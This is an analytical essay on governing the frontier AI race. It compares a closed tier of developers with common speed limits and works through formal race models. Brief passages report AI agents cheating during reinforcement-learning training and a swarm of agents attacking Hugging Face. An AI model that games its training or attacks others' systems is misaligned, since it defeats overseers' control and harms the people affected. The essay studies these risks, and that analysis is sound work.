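One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post argued that extra projects are dangerous even if nobody races, because each new AGI might be misaligned. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this danger doesn't depend on anyone misjudging the risk. The commenter also thought attack is easier than defence, so one misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent.

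One reply is that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one responsible company might make the rest safer. It could share a method that works, publish strong evidence that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or prove that a company can be careful and still make money. One proponent of this view would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The five would certainly produce some misaligned systems, but also aligned ones to oppose them, whereas with a single project there would be a 60% chance that the only such system was misaligned.

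The choice therefore depends on whether aligned systems could contain misaligned ones. The author thought they probably could for the next few years, but might not once AI could design world-ending weapons. On that view, closing the field early would be a mistake because it would prevent experiments that are still fairly safe, but closing it later might be right.

### A single project for pre-training only

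Davidson and Hadshar also suggest a compromise, which a comment under the post sets out in more detail. Developers first pre-train a large language model on enormous amounts of text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant or agent. Under the compromise, a single project would do all the pre-training and test the results for catastrophic risks. It would do only the post-training it needed for this work, including making agents for AI research. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access to them.

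The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend large profits on lobbying. American companies also couldn't race each other to pre-train larger models, because only the project would be allowed to. The comment's author says more work is needed to find out whether anyone could limit the project's power this way.

But the compromise would leave much of the race in place. The US standards agency NIST links the kind of cheating that Gray Swan measured to reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training to reward a model for completing tasks. MIRI notes that a model becomes more likely to cheat again if its cheating succeeds during training. Companies that started from the same model could still rush reinforcement learning, and might end up with agents that differ as widely as the ones in the table. The project would also keep its own research agents, and competition with China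 would still give it a reason to use them to go faster.

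## The case for slowing every developer instead of excluding most

A developer that slows down alone uses up its lead. An enforcer tier would deal with this by removing most of the rivals, while a common rule would slow the rivals down too. If a rule halves the speed of both the leader and its nearest rival, the rival doesn't catch up, and no developer has to be excluded.

People who disagree about much else want some version of this. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants the United States and China to slow down together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the democracies to slow down while staying ahead of China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), goes further and proposes halting dangerous advances until developers can continue without risks such as human extinction.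 People would keep the safe AI applications they already have.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, developers are on course by 2030 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040.

The two governments verify that neither is breaking the agreement. Several companies in several countries stay at a similar level of capability, and research at the sites where they train frontier models is open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, wants a regime in which "the ideas themselves are required to be totally transparent to the public". According to readers who discussed the plan online, AI would improve mainly through more computing power, while the agreement deliberately held back better algorithms.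 That should make the pace easier to control, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but not researchers' ideas. This method doesn't depend on having few companies, since a new company that accepted inspections would only add more chips to count.

A closed tier would probably keep its methods secret, if only to stop outsiders from copying them. One danger is a power grab like the one that tempts some leaders of the merged project in *AI 2027*. If several companies had equally strong systems, anyone attempting a power grab would have to contend with the others. One author also argued in the online discussion that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the developers' safety cases. Secrecy could also make the race worse, because governments that Washington shut out of its research would have more reason to invest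 in their own.

The author was replying to a commenter who wanted much more secrecy. The commenter expected someone to discover a far more efficient learning algorithm that, if published, could let people build superhuman AI on modest hardware that no inspector would notice. Governments have restricted research on military radar and nuclear weapons for decades, and the commenter wanted comparable limits on AI. Only researchers with security clearance would learn about advanced methods, sharing them would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would be constantly present in each other's laboratories. This is close to an enforcer tier with two members, although the commenter would have preferred to ban building new models entirely.

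Another commenter asked what would happen once both governments had such an algorithm. Each could secretly run many superintelligent systems. The deal would then survive only if both governments feared misaligned AI enough not to cheat, even knowing that the other could. That takes more conviction than keeping an agreement that each side can check. The critic accepted that extinction would still be very likely at that point, but thought any delay was worth having.

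Openness could therefore give a dangerous idea to everyone, while secrecy could reserve it for the two governments best able to exploit it. Which is worse depends on how much someone with few chips could do with a new idea. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would limit what a clever outsider could achieve. Another pointed out that Plan A makes a breakthrough more dangerous, because the world would have built a great deal of hardware while holding algorithms back. A third preferred the reverse policy, letting algorithms improve but heavily restricting the supply of chips, and thought that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

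One reader thought Plan A's authors expected the treaty to collapse eventually, and so wanted to slow AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead. A defender of a closed tier could object that after the collapse the companies would resume racing almost level, and none would have a lead that allowed it to be cautious. Plan A makes sense only if the work done before the collapse is worth more than that lead would have been. Its authors are not certain of their choice. They also sketched Plan S, a longer and stricter halt, which one of them said might be better.

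### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

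He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. It does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment.

His first step is for each leading company to host a resident team of outside evaluators with employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how they are trained. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. In the third,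 the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them. The steps need not come in this order.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about who should be ahead. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, keep export controls in place, and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. If China's government accepted his terms, it would be agreeing to stay behind. It might do that if it were frightened enough of AI, but it has a better reason to accept Plan A. The American government would have to give up its current advantage under Plan A.

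### Which steps anyone has taken

Developers have made the most progress on the first step. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

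OpenAI followed Anthropic within about a month, which looks like a small race to the top. Amodei tries to start such races. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But OpenAI also had the Hugging Face attack to answer for, and by then it had signed an accord with the White House that included independent audits.

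President Trump published that document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic.

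The companies promised four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In such arrangements, the staff who build a product usually apply the controls, separate staff monitor them, outsiders audit both, and the board answers for the result. This could catch a company that skips its own tests, if the auditors are competent and free to report what they find.

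Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. The signatories treat it as "morally binding", so a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment rather than a fine, although the accord leaves room for Congress to legislate later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits speed, so a company could satisfy its auditors and board and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

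The second step therefore exists only in part. The leading American companies have made a shared promise about checks but have not agreed to limit the rate of progress. The administration seems unlikely to impose a limit soon. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

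On the third step, the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). By late November he had met Xi Jinping again and said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke reports that he gave no details. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast its developers may go.

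### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. As part of the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for its own models and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

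These are real delays, and Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its rivals, which counts a little against the view that no company can slow down alone. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though investors may have thought the delays were too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also thought they were too short, and was appalled. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, the driver needs to stop, but Amodei is offering to slow to about 85.

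Some arithmetic supports Häggström on the size of the delay. During a waiting period, researchers can go on using the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/r)

days of progress. A model that doubles the speed of research (r = 2) turns a 14-day wait into a loss of seven days. Häggström's optimistic assumption is that developers need six more generations of models once recursive self-improvement takes off. In that case Anthropic's rule would gain about six weeks in all. A wait of 60 to 90 days would gain six to nine months. Even if research stopped completely during every wait, six waits of that length would gain 12 to 18 months, which only just reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. The other parts of his law would have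 to supply the rest.

### Whether anyone could enforce the rule

A common rule covers more developers than a tier would, and each has a reason to cheat if it thinks the others might. But their number may not be the main difficulty. If twenty developers each had a resident team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 120 evaluators in total. Finding that many would be hard because the profession is small and already struggles to keep up, but employing them would cost little compared with what the developers spend.

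Deciding what the evaluators should measure is harder. Enforcers need to know whether an outsider is building advanced agents at all, while inspectors enforcing a speed limit must judge how fast a permitted developer is going, which depends partly on new algorithms they can't see. Even the 14-day rule requires judging the purpose of research, since Anthropic promised to keep new models out of research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". If an engineer asks the new model to fix a fault in the training software, the repair might serve both alignment and capability research.

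Embedded evaluators also can't inspect a laboratory they don't know exists. Both arrangements have this problem, because a tier of trusted enforcers also has to search the world for hidden projects. The technical tools for this work are immature. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government pay for verification research and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's help, which would matter if China refused inspections.

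Even good monitoring achieves little without consequences. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is criticizing Amodei's first step, but his point applies equally to the accord. Amodei partly agrees, since he has asked governments from the start to require embedded evaluators at other companies. Until they do, an evaluator who finds a broken promise can publicize it but can't stop a training run.

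### Incumbents and antitrust law

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks this is why the industry can't regulate itself. He also observes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

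Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If they barred developers from more than doubling their training computation each year, a company that used four times as much as a newcomer would keep that ratio for as long as both grew at the limit. If they instead set one ceiling on computation for all developers and raised it over time, a newcomer could reach the ceiling as quickly as it was able to, and the leaders would lose part of their advantage.

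Anthropic's waiting period resembles a ceiling because it applies only to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. A similar law would slow the leader without affecting a company in tenth place. This partly addresses the worry about favouring incumbents, but it would also bring followers closer to the leader. If the rule then failed, more developers would be within reach of first place. Other parts of Amodei's law could favour large companies, because audits and risk assessments cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue. Lawmakers could exempt small developers that weren't building dangerous systems.

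Antitrust law also poses a difficulty. In the United States, it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to postpone better models could look like such a restriction. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They think companies can hold suitably structured safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership.

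This objection applies to private agreements, so the government could avoid it by setting the limit itself. Each company would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with its competitors. The objection would be stronger against an enforcer tier that companies set up among themselves, because its members would be agreeing to keep newcomers out as well as to slow down.

### Whether a common rule would become a closed tier

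Somebody has to stop developers who refuse to obey a common rule. If the United States and China agreed to slow down and a third country did not, they would have to bring it into the agreement or keep it from building a frontier data centre. If they blocked it, they would be excluding others, as the members of a tier would. Under a common rule, though, an excluded developer could get in by accepting inspection, and the enforcers would have to obey the same limit.

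That difference could disappear over time. Every new training site needs inspectors and gives cheats another place to hide, so the governments might prefer to stop approving new ones. Few companies can afford a frontier data centre anyway. The strongest pressure would come if researchers at an open site found a way to build superhuman AI with very little hardware, the kind of discovery Plan A's critic expected. Both governments would want to classify it, and an agreement that began by slowing every developer would then allow only people those two governments trusted to work at the frontier.

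Amodei's plan starts out closer to a tier than Plan A does, because companies in democratic countries would set limits for themselves while export controls held Chinese developers back. It still isn't a tier, since new companies in those countries could join and nobody would forbid China to build agents with the chips it has. An Indian company willing to admit evaluators could in principle reach the frontier under either plan. An equally willing Chinese company could do so under Plan A, but would have trouble buying the chips under Amodei's.

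## How the number of developers affects speed and risk in formal models

A modeler can change the number of developers while holding everything else fixed, which no government could do with the real industry. In all of the several AI models that do this, a developer can improve its chance of winning a valuable prize by accepting more danger, and a catastrophe harms everyone in the race. In most of them, having fewer developers makes the race safer, but in some, a developer takes the greatest risks when it has exactly one rival. If those models are right, cutting the field from ten developers to two would lead each remaining developer to take more risks than before.

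### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams never finish their AIs, so their precautions don't reduce this risk.

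A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change given what the others have chosen. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth e × s more to the team than losing, so it gains ε × e × s/μ. In exchange, its own project becomes more likely to end in disaster, by ε. This matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost,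 which gives

s = μ/(e × n),

or total safety if μ is at least e × n.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. A team gains the same amount from cutting corners however many rivals it has, but the expected harm from doing so falls as the number of teams grows, because a team's poor precautions cause harm only if it wins.

In this formula, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as four with an enmity of 0.5. A tier made up of the United States and China could therefore be more dangerous than a field of several companies that don't much mind losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. To reduce the number of teams, they recommend encouraging groups to merge.

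Sharing the winnings works the same way as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to give part of any enormous profit to good causes, so that they lose less if a rival wins. In the version where all teams know each other's capabilities, and μ and e are again 1, three firms have a 75% chance of disaster. Removing one firm lowers this to 67%. If all three firms stay but pledge half the prize to causes towards which they have an enmity of only 0.4, the formula gives 61%. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would gain from joining such a scheme under a wide range of conditions, which gives them a reason to cooperate that firms shut out by a tier lack.

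Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. But with μ = 1, which makes skill less important relative to risk-taking, it is 56% for two teams and 72% for five. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the risk is already about 5% or less, so the exception doesn't help much in the situations people worry about.

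A sole team in this model would choose total safety, because precautions only slow it down and it has no competitors. This result follows from how Armstrong and colleagues set up the model, so it isn't evidence that a real monopolist would be careful.

### Firms with limited resources

Precautions also require money and computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. If more firms split the same total resources, a larger share of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

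Merging ten firms into three would therefore move resources towards safety even if the industry kept all its chips. This fits a tier of enforcers created by a merger like the one in *AI 2027*. It fits less well if the enforcers switch off outsiders' data centres, because that also reduces the industry's total computing power.

In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, AGI is so dangerous that achieving it has negative expected value, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose twenty firms are racing and there is a 40% chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. A firm that quits still faces a risk of almost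 40% and gives up its chance of the prize, so none has a reason to leave, even if all twenty would prefer that nobody built AGI.

It is less clear whether a small tier would escape this trap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in a race between just two players. In this region, competitive pressure forces both to invest and deploy as fast as possible, even though they expect to lose by it and risk a shared catastrophe.

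In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic when it arrives if the number of firms is below the critical size, and more likely if the number is above it. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors can use the extra resources to do more safety work alongside their capabilities work. This is plausibly because they expect to gain from AGI and so have something to protect, while firms in a crowded field would put the extra resources into getting ahead.

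This is a problem for anyone who wants a tier to be both small and slow. If the tier were below the critical size, rationing its members' chips would delay AGI but make it more dangerous on arrival. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would mean fewer developers but not necessarily slower ones. Nobody knows the critical size for the real industry, or therefore whether limiting computing power would raise or lower the risk from a tier of, for example, three developers.

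In the model, adding a developer can also help. A government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to be more cautious.

### What a month of delay has to save

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long developers would be willing to wait. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses one research share, the part of its computing power it uses to make models more capable, and keeps it for the whole period. Another 5% of its computing power goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

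Each month of the takeoff carries some hazard of catastrophe, and the monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11% probability of catastrophe. Going more slowly leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability, which lowers the cumulative hazard in Gan's main scenario.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month would save enough hazard. Gan measures the saving as the cut in cumulative hazard if the whole industry waited a month. In a race between N equally matched developers, the cut must be at least

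Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

Here r is the monthly discount rate, the share of its value that a payoff loses when it comes a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25%. Π is the value of the prize for commercial leadership, which one developer wins. B is what each developer's business is worth without the prize, as long as no catastrophe happens. Gan sets Π at three times B. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by about 2.5.

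With three developers, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, and arriving a month before the others raises that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. A developer's expected stake is 2B, made up of its business, worth B, and a third of a prize worth 3B. The better odds raise the value of that stake by 2.5%, and avoiding a month of discounting adds 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%. A developer that waits alone reduces only the danger from its own systems, which is a third of the industry's. It will therefore wait only if the same delay across the whole industry would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

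The same calculation for other numbers of developers gives these results:

| Developers | Cut in hazard that a month of delay must bring | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

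These are scenario calculations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% for three developers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would put half their computing power into research. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and the model's output is how the other rows compare with it. Four developers already race as hard as the model allows, with only the required 5% of their computing power going to safety, so a fifth developer would leave the result at 81%.

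In this scenario, a month of delay reduces risk more when developers are moving fast than when they are moving slowly. Developers that will delay only for a large reduction in risk therefore settle on a high speed. A sole developer will delay for a much smaller reduction, so it keeps slowing down until its research has nearly stopped.

A sole developer behaves like three developers under a common rule because the same two pressures disappear in both cases. When N is 1, N − 1 is zero, so the prize drops out of the formula because there is no rival to take it from. The sole developer's own systems create all of the danger, so waiting reduces all of it. Under a common rule, no developer loses ground to a rival, and whoever sets the rule can count the full reduction in danger.

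Most of the benefit of having fewer developers comes from removing the last rival. Going from four developers to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47. A tier of two developers would still race, with roughly even odds of catastrophe.

All these figures depend on how dangerous AI is to begin with and how long the takeoff lasts. If three developers racing at full speed had a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. With κ unchanged, three developers would spend the maximum 95% on research if the takeoff at full speed took 9 months, but only 33% if it took 36.

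Even the 6% is the optimum for the developers, because Gan counts only what they stand to lose. The rest of the world would lose far more in a catastrophe and might want them to go even more slowly. But Gan also leaves out the benefits of AI to the rest of the world, which might want them sooner than 69 months.

### Ways to slow down without removing developers

The full common rule would keep research near zero for years, and it is hard to imagine companies or governments accepting it. Gan also tries a milder rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months. Under the best version, three developers spend 7.7% of their computing power on research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. In the same scenario, removing one of the three developers and leaving the other two without a rule lowers it slightly less, to 53%.

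Making the race less decisive has a similar effect. If κ were half as large, so that a head start mattered less, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would be 49%. κ might be lower if customers could easily switch to a better model that came out later. Enmity plays a similar role in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In both models, what a developer loses by coming second matters about as much as how many rivals it has.

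Restraint by one developer reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of three developers alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, Gan calculates that the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the probability is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so. The careful developer would also be tempted to speed up again, so a voluntary promise to go slowly probably wouldn't last.

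How rivals react when one developer slows down slightly also depends on the number of developers, N. In Gan's model, rivals slow down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two developers, N(N − 2) is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which equals Gan's value for Π/B, so the others don't react. With four it is 8, so they speed up. When one of two developers drops back, the other is comfortably ahead and has less to gain from hurrying, but when one of four drops back, the remaining three are still level with each other and each has a better chance at the prize.

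This is an argument for a very small tier that doesn't require its members to trust each other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint in general. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

Gan also considers what would happen if developers immediately published every discovery about capabilities. None could get ahead, because each developer's research would also advance the others' systems. Each would therefore take account of the whole danger its work created. However many developers there were, they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even if they still made their decisions separately.

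Gan calls this open source in its ideal form and warns that real releases would fall short. A developer that published late would have a head start until it did, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to the published findings.

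A closed tier could try to avoid that last problem by having its members share everything with each other and nothing with outsiders. Preventing leaks would be part of the enforcement work they already do. If this succeeded, the members would stop racing each other, and the size of the tier would no longer affect its speed. But each member would have to show its rivals everything it knew, and two hostile governments might find that harder than agreeing to a limit on the speed of development.

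In Gan's model, safety audits like those in the White House accord would not slow the race, because they don't change what a developer gains by arriving early. Suppose audits led every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. Three racing developers would raise their research share to 75% by taking computing power from their customers, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

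### Models in which two developers are the worst case

Economists often study rivalry with a Tullock contest. Each of n players decides how much effort to put in, and a player's chance of winning a prize worth V equals its share of the total effort. A player stops when one more unit of effort would add exactly one unit to its expected winnings. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general solution. If all players value the prize equally, each one's effort is

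(n − 1)V/n².

Each player's effort comes to 0.25V with two players, 0.22V with three and 0.09V with ten. A player with nine rivals is unlikely to win whatever it does, so it has less to gain from trying harder than a player with one rival. Total effort still grows with the number of players, from 0.5V for two to 0.9V for ten. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) uses a different cost of effort and also finds that each player's effort falls as the group grows.

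If effort stands for the speed of AI research, cutting the field from ten developers to a tier of two would nearly halve total effort but almost triple each remaining member's. The tier is safer if every bit of research adds to the danger, but less safe if safety depends on each member having time to test its own systems. A single player makes no effort in this contest because it wins anyway.

In the general solution, if two players value the prize equally and a third values it less than half as much, the third makes no effort, so banning it would change nothing. Similarly, a tier that shut out only developers with little interest in leading the field would not slow the leaders down.

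*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) adds the risk of catastrophe to a Tullock contest. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. A less restricted technology is stronger and more likely to win, but beyond some unknown point it destroys everyone, and the least careful player determines the risk. Polborn finds that a single developer would be safer than several, that two competitors are the worst case, and that each competitor becomes more careful as more are added.

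In one of Polborn's examples, the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. If being 10% stronger improves a technology's odds against a rival by about a third, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. In a much more decisive contest, where being 10% stronger makes the odds about 17 times better, the probability is 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. Making the contest less decisive therefore reduces the risk far more than adding competitors does. These figures describe the best equilibrium in each case. Another equilibrium always exists in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because no player can make the world safer by being careful alone.

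All players in this model end up equally careless, and how careless they are depends on the player that most wants to win. Keeping out the most reckless developer could therefore matter more than the number of members, as with the unilateralist's curse.

Polborn also wrote, with two other economists, the 2026 model in which more firms make the race riskier. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how a developer's gains and costs from taking a risk change as the field grows. In the simplest case by Armstrong and colleagues, the gain stays the same, but the cost shrinks because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. In Polborn's model, a catastrophe is equally bad for a player however many rivals it has, but the gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to beat all of them.

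Gan's paper offers a useful test because it includes a variant that changes only how much hazard each developer contributes. In the main version, each developer's systems carry an equal share of the industry's hazard, so adding a developer reduces every other developer's share. In the variant, each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The table shows the gain from arriving a month earlier and the cut in hazard a developer would need to accept a month's delay. To keep the two versions comparable, the cut always refers to the hazard that three developers would save by waiting.

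| Developers | Gain from arriving a month earlier | Required cut, main version | Required cut, fixed hazard per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| Two | 2.50% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Three | 2.75% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Four | 2.66% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Five | 2.50% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The gain hardly changes between two developers and five, but in the main version the required cut rises from 5.0% to 12.5%. Nearly all of the extra racing therefore comes from the assumption that each developer is responsible for a smaller part of the danger. In the variant, the pressure on each developer is highest with three developers if the prize is worth 3B, and with five if it is worth 15B.

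The fixed-hazard variant seems more realistic for accidents that start inside one company, because the agents at five companies don't become safer when a sixth begins training dangerous agents. The main version makes more sense if the companies divide a fixed amount of risky work, as they might if they shared a limited supply of chips.

In the variant, two developers would choose the same research share as five, so reducing the field from five to two would not slow those that remained. It would still cut the industry's cumulative hazard by 60%, because two developers would be taking risks instead of five. This supports the more modest case for a tier, which doesn't depend on its members slowing down. Slowing each member would require removing all but one of them or imposing a binding rule on those that remained.

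## Whether the remaining members would race each other

In most of those models, developers choose once how careful to be and stick to it. Members of a real tier could watch each other for years and change course. With two members, each could slow down when the other did, and return to full speed if the other broke a promise. They could restrain each other this way without a regulator, though they might also race as before.

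### Two developers and an advancing safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard of disaster, which can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

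Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both earn more when they advance together. If both pace, they move at speed g, stay level with the threshold and run no risk. If both race, they keep moving further above it.

An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by departing from it. Which outcomes are stable depends on the hazard the firms would face if they raced:

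| Hazard of racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

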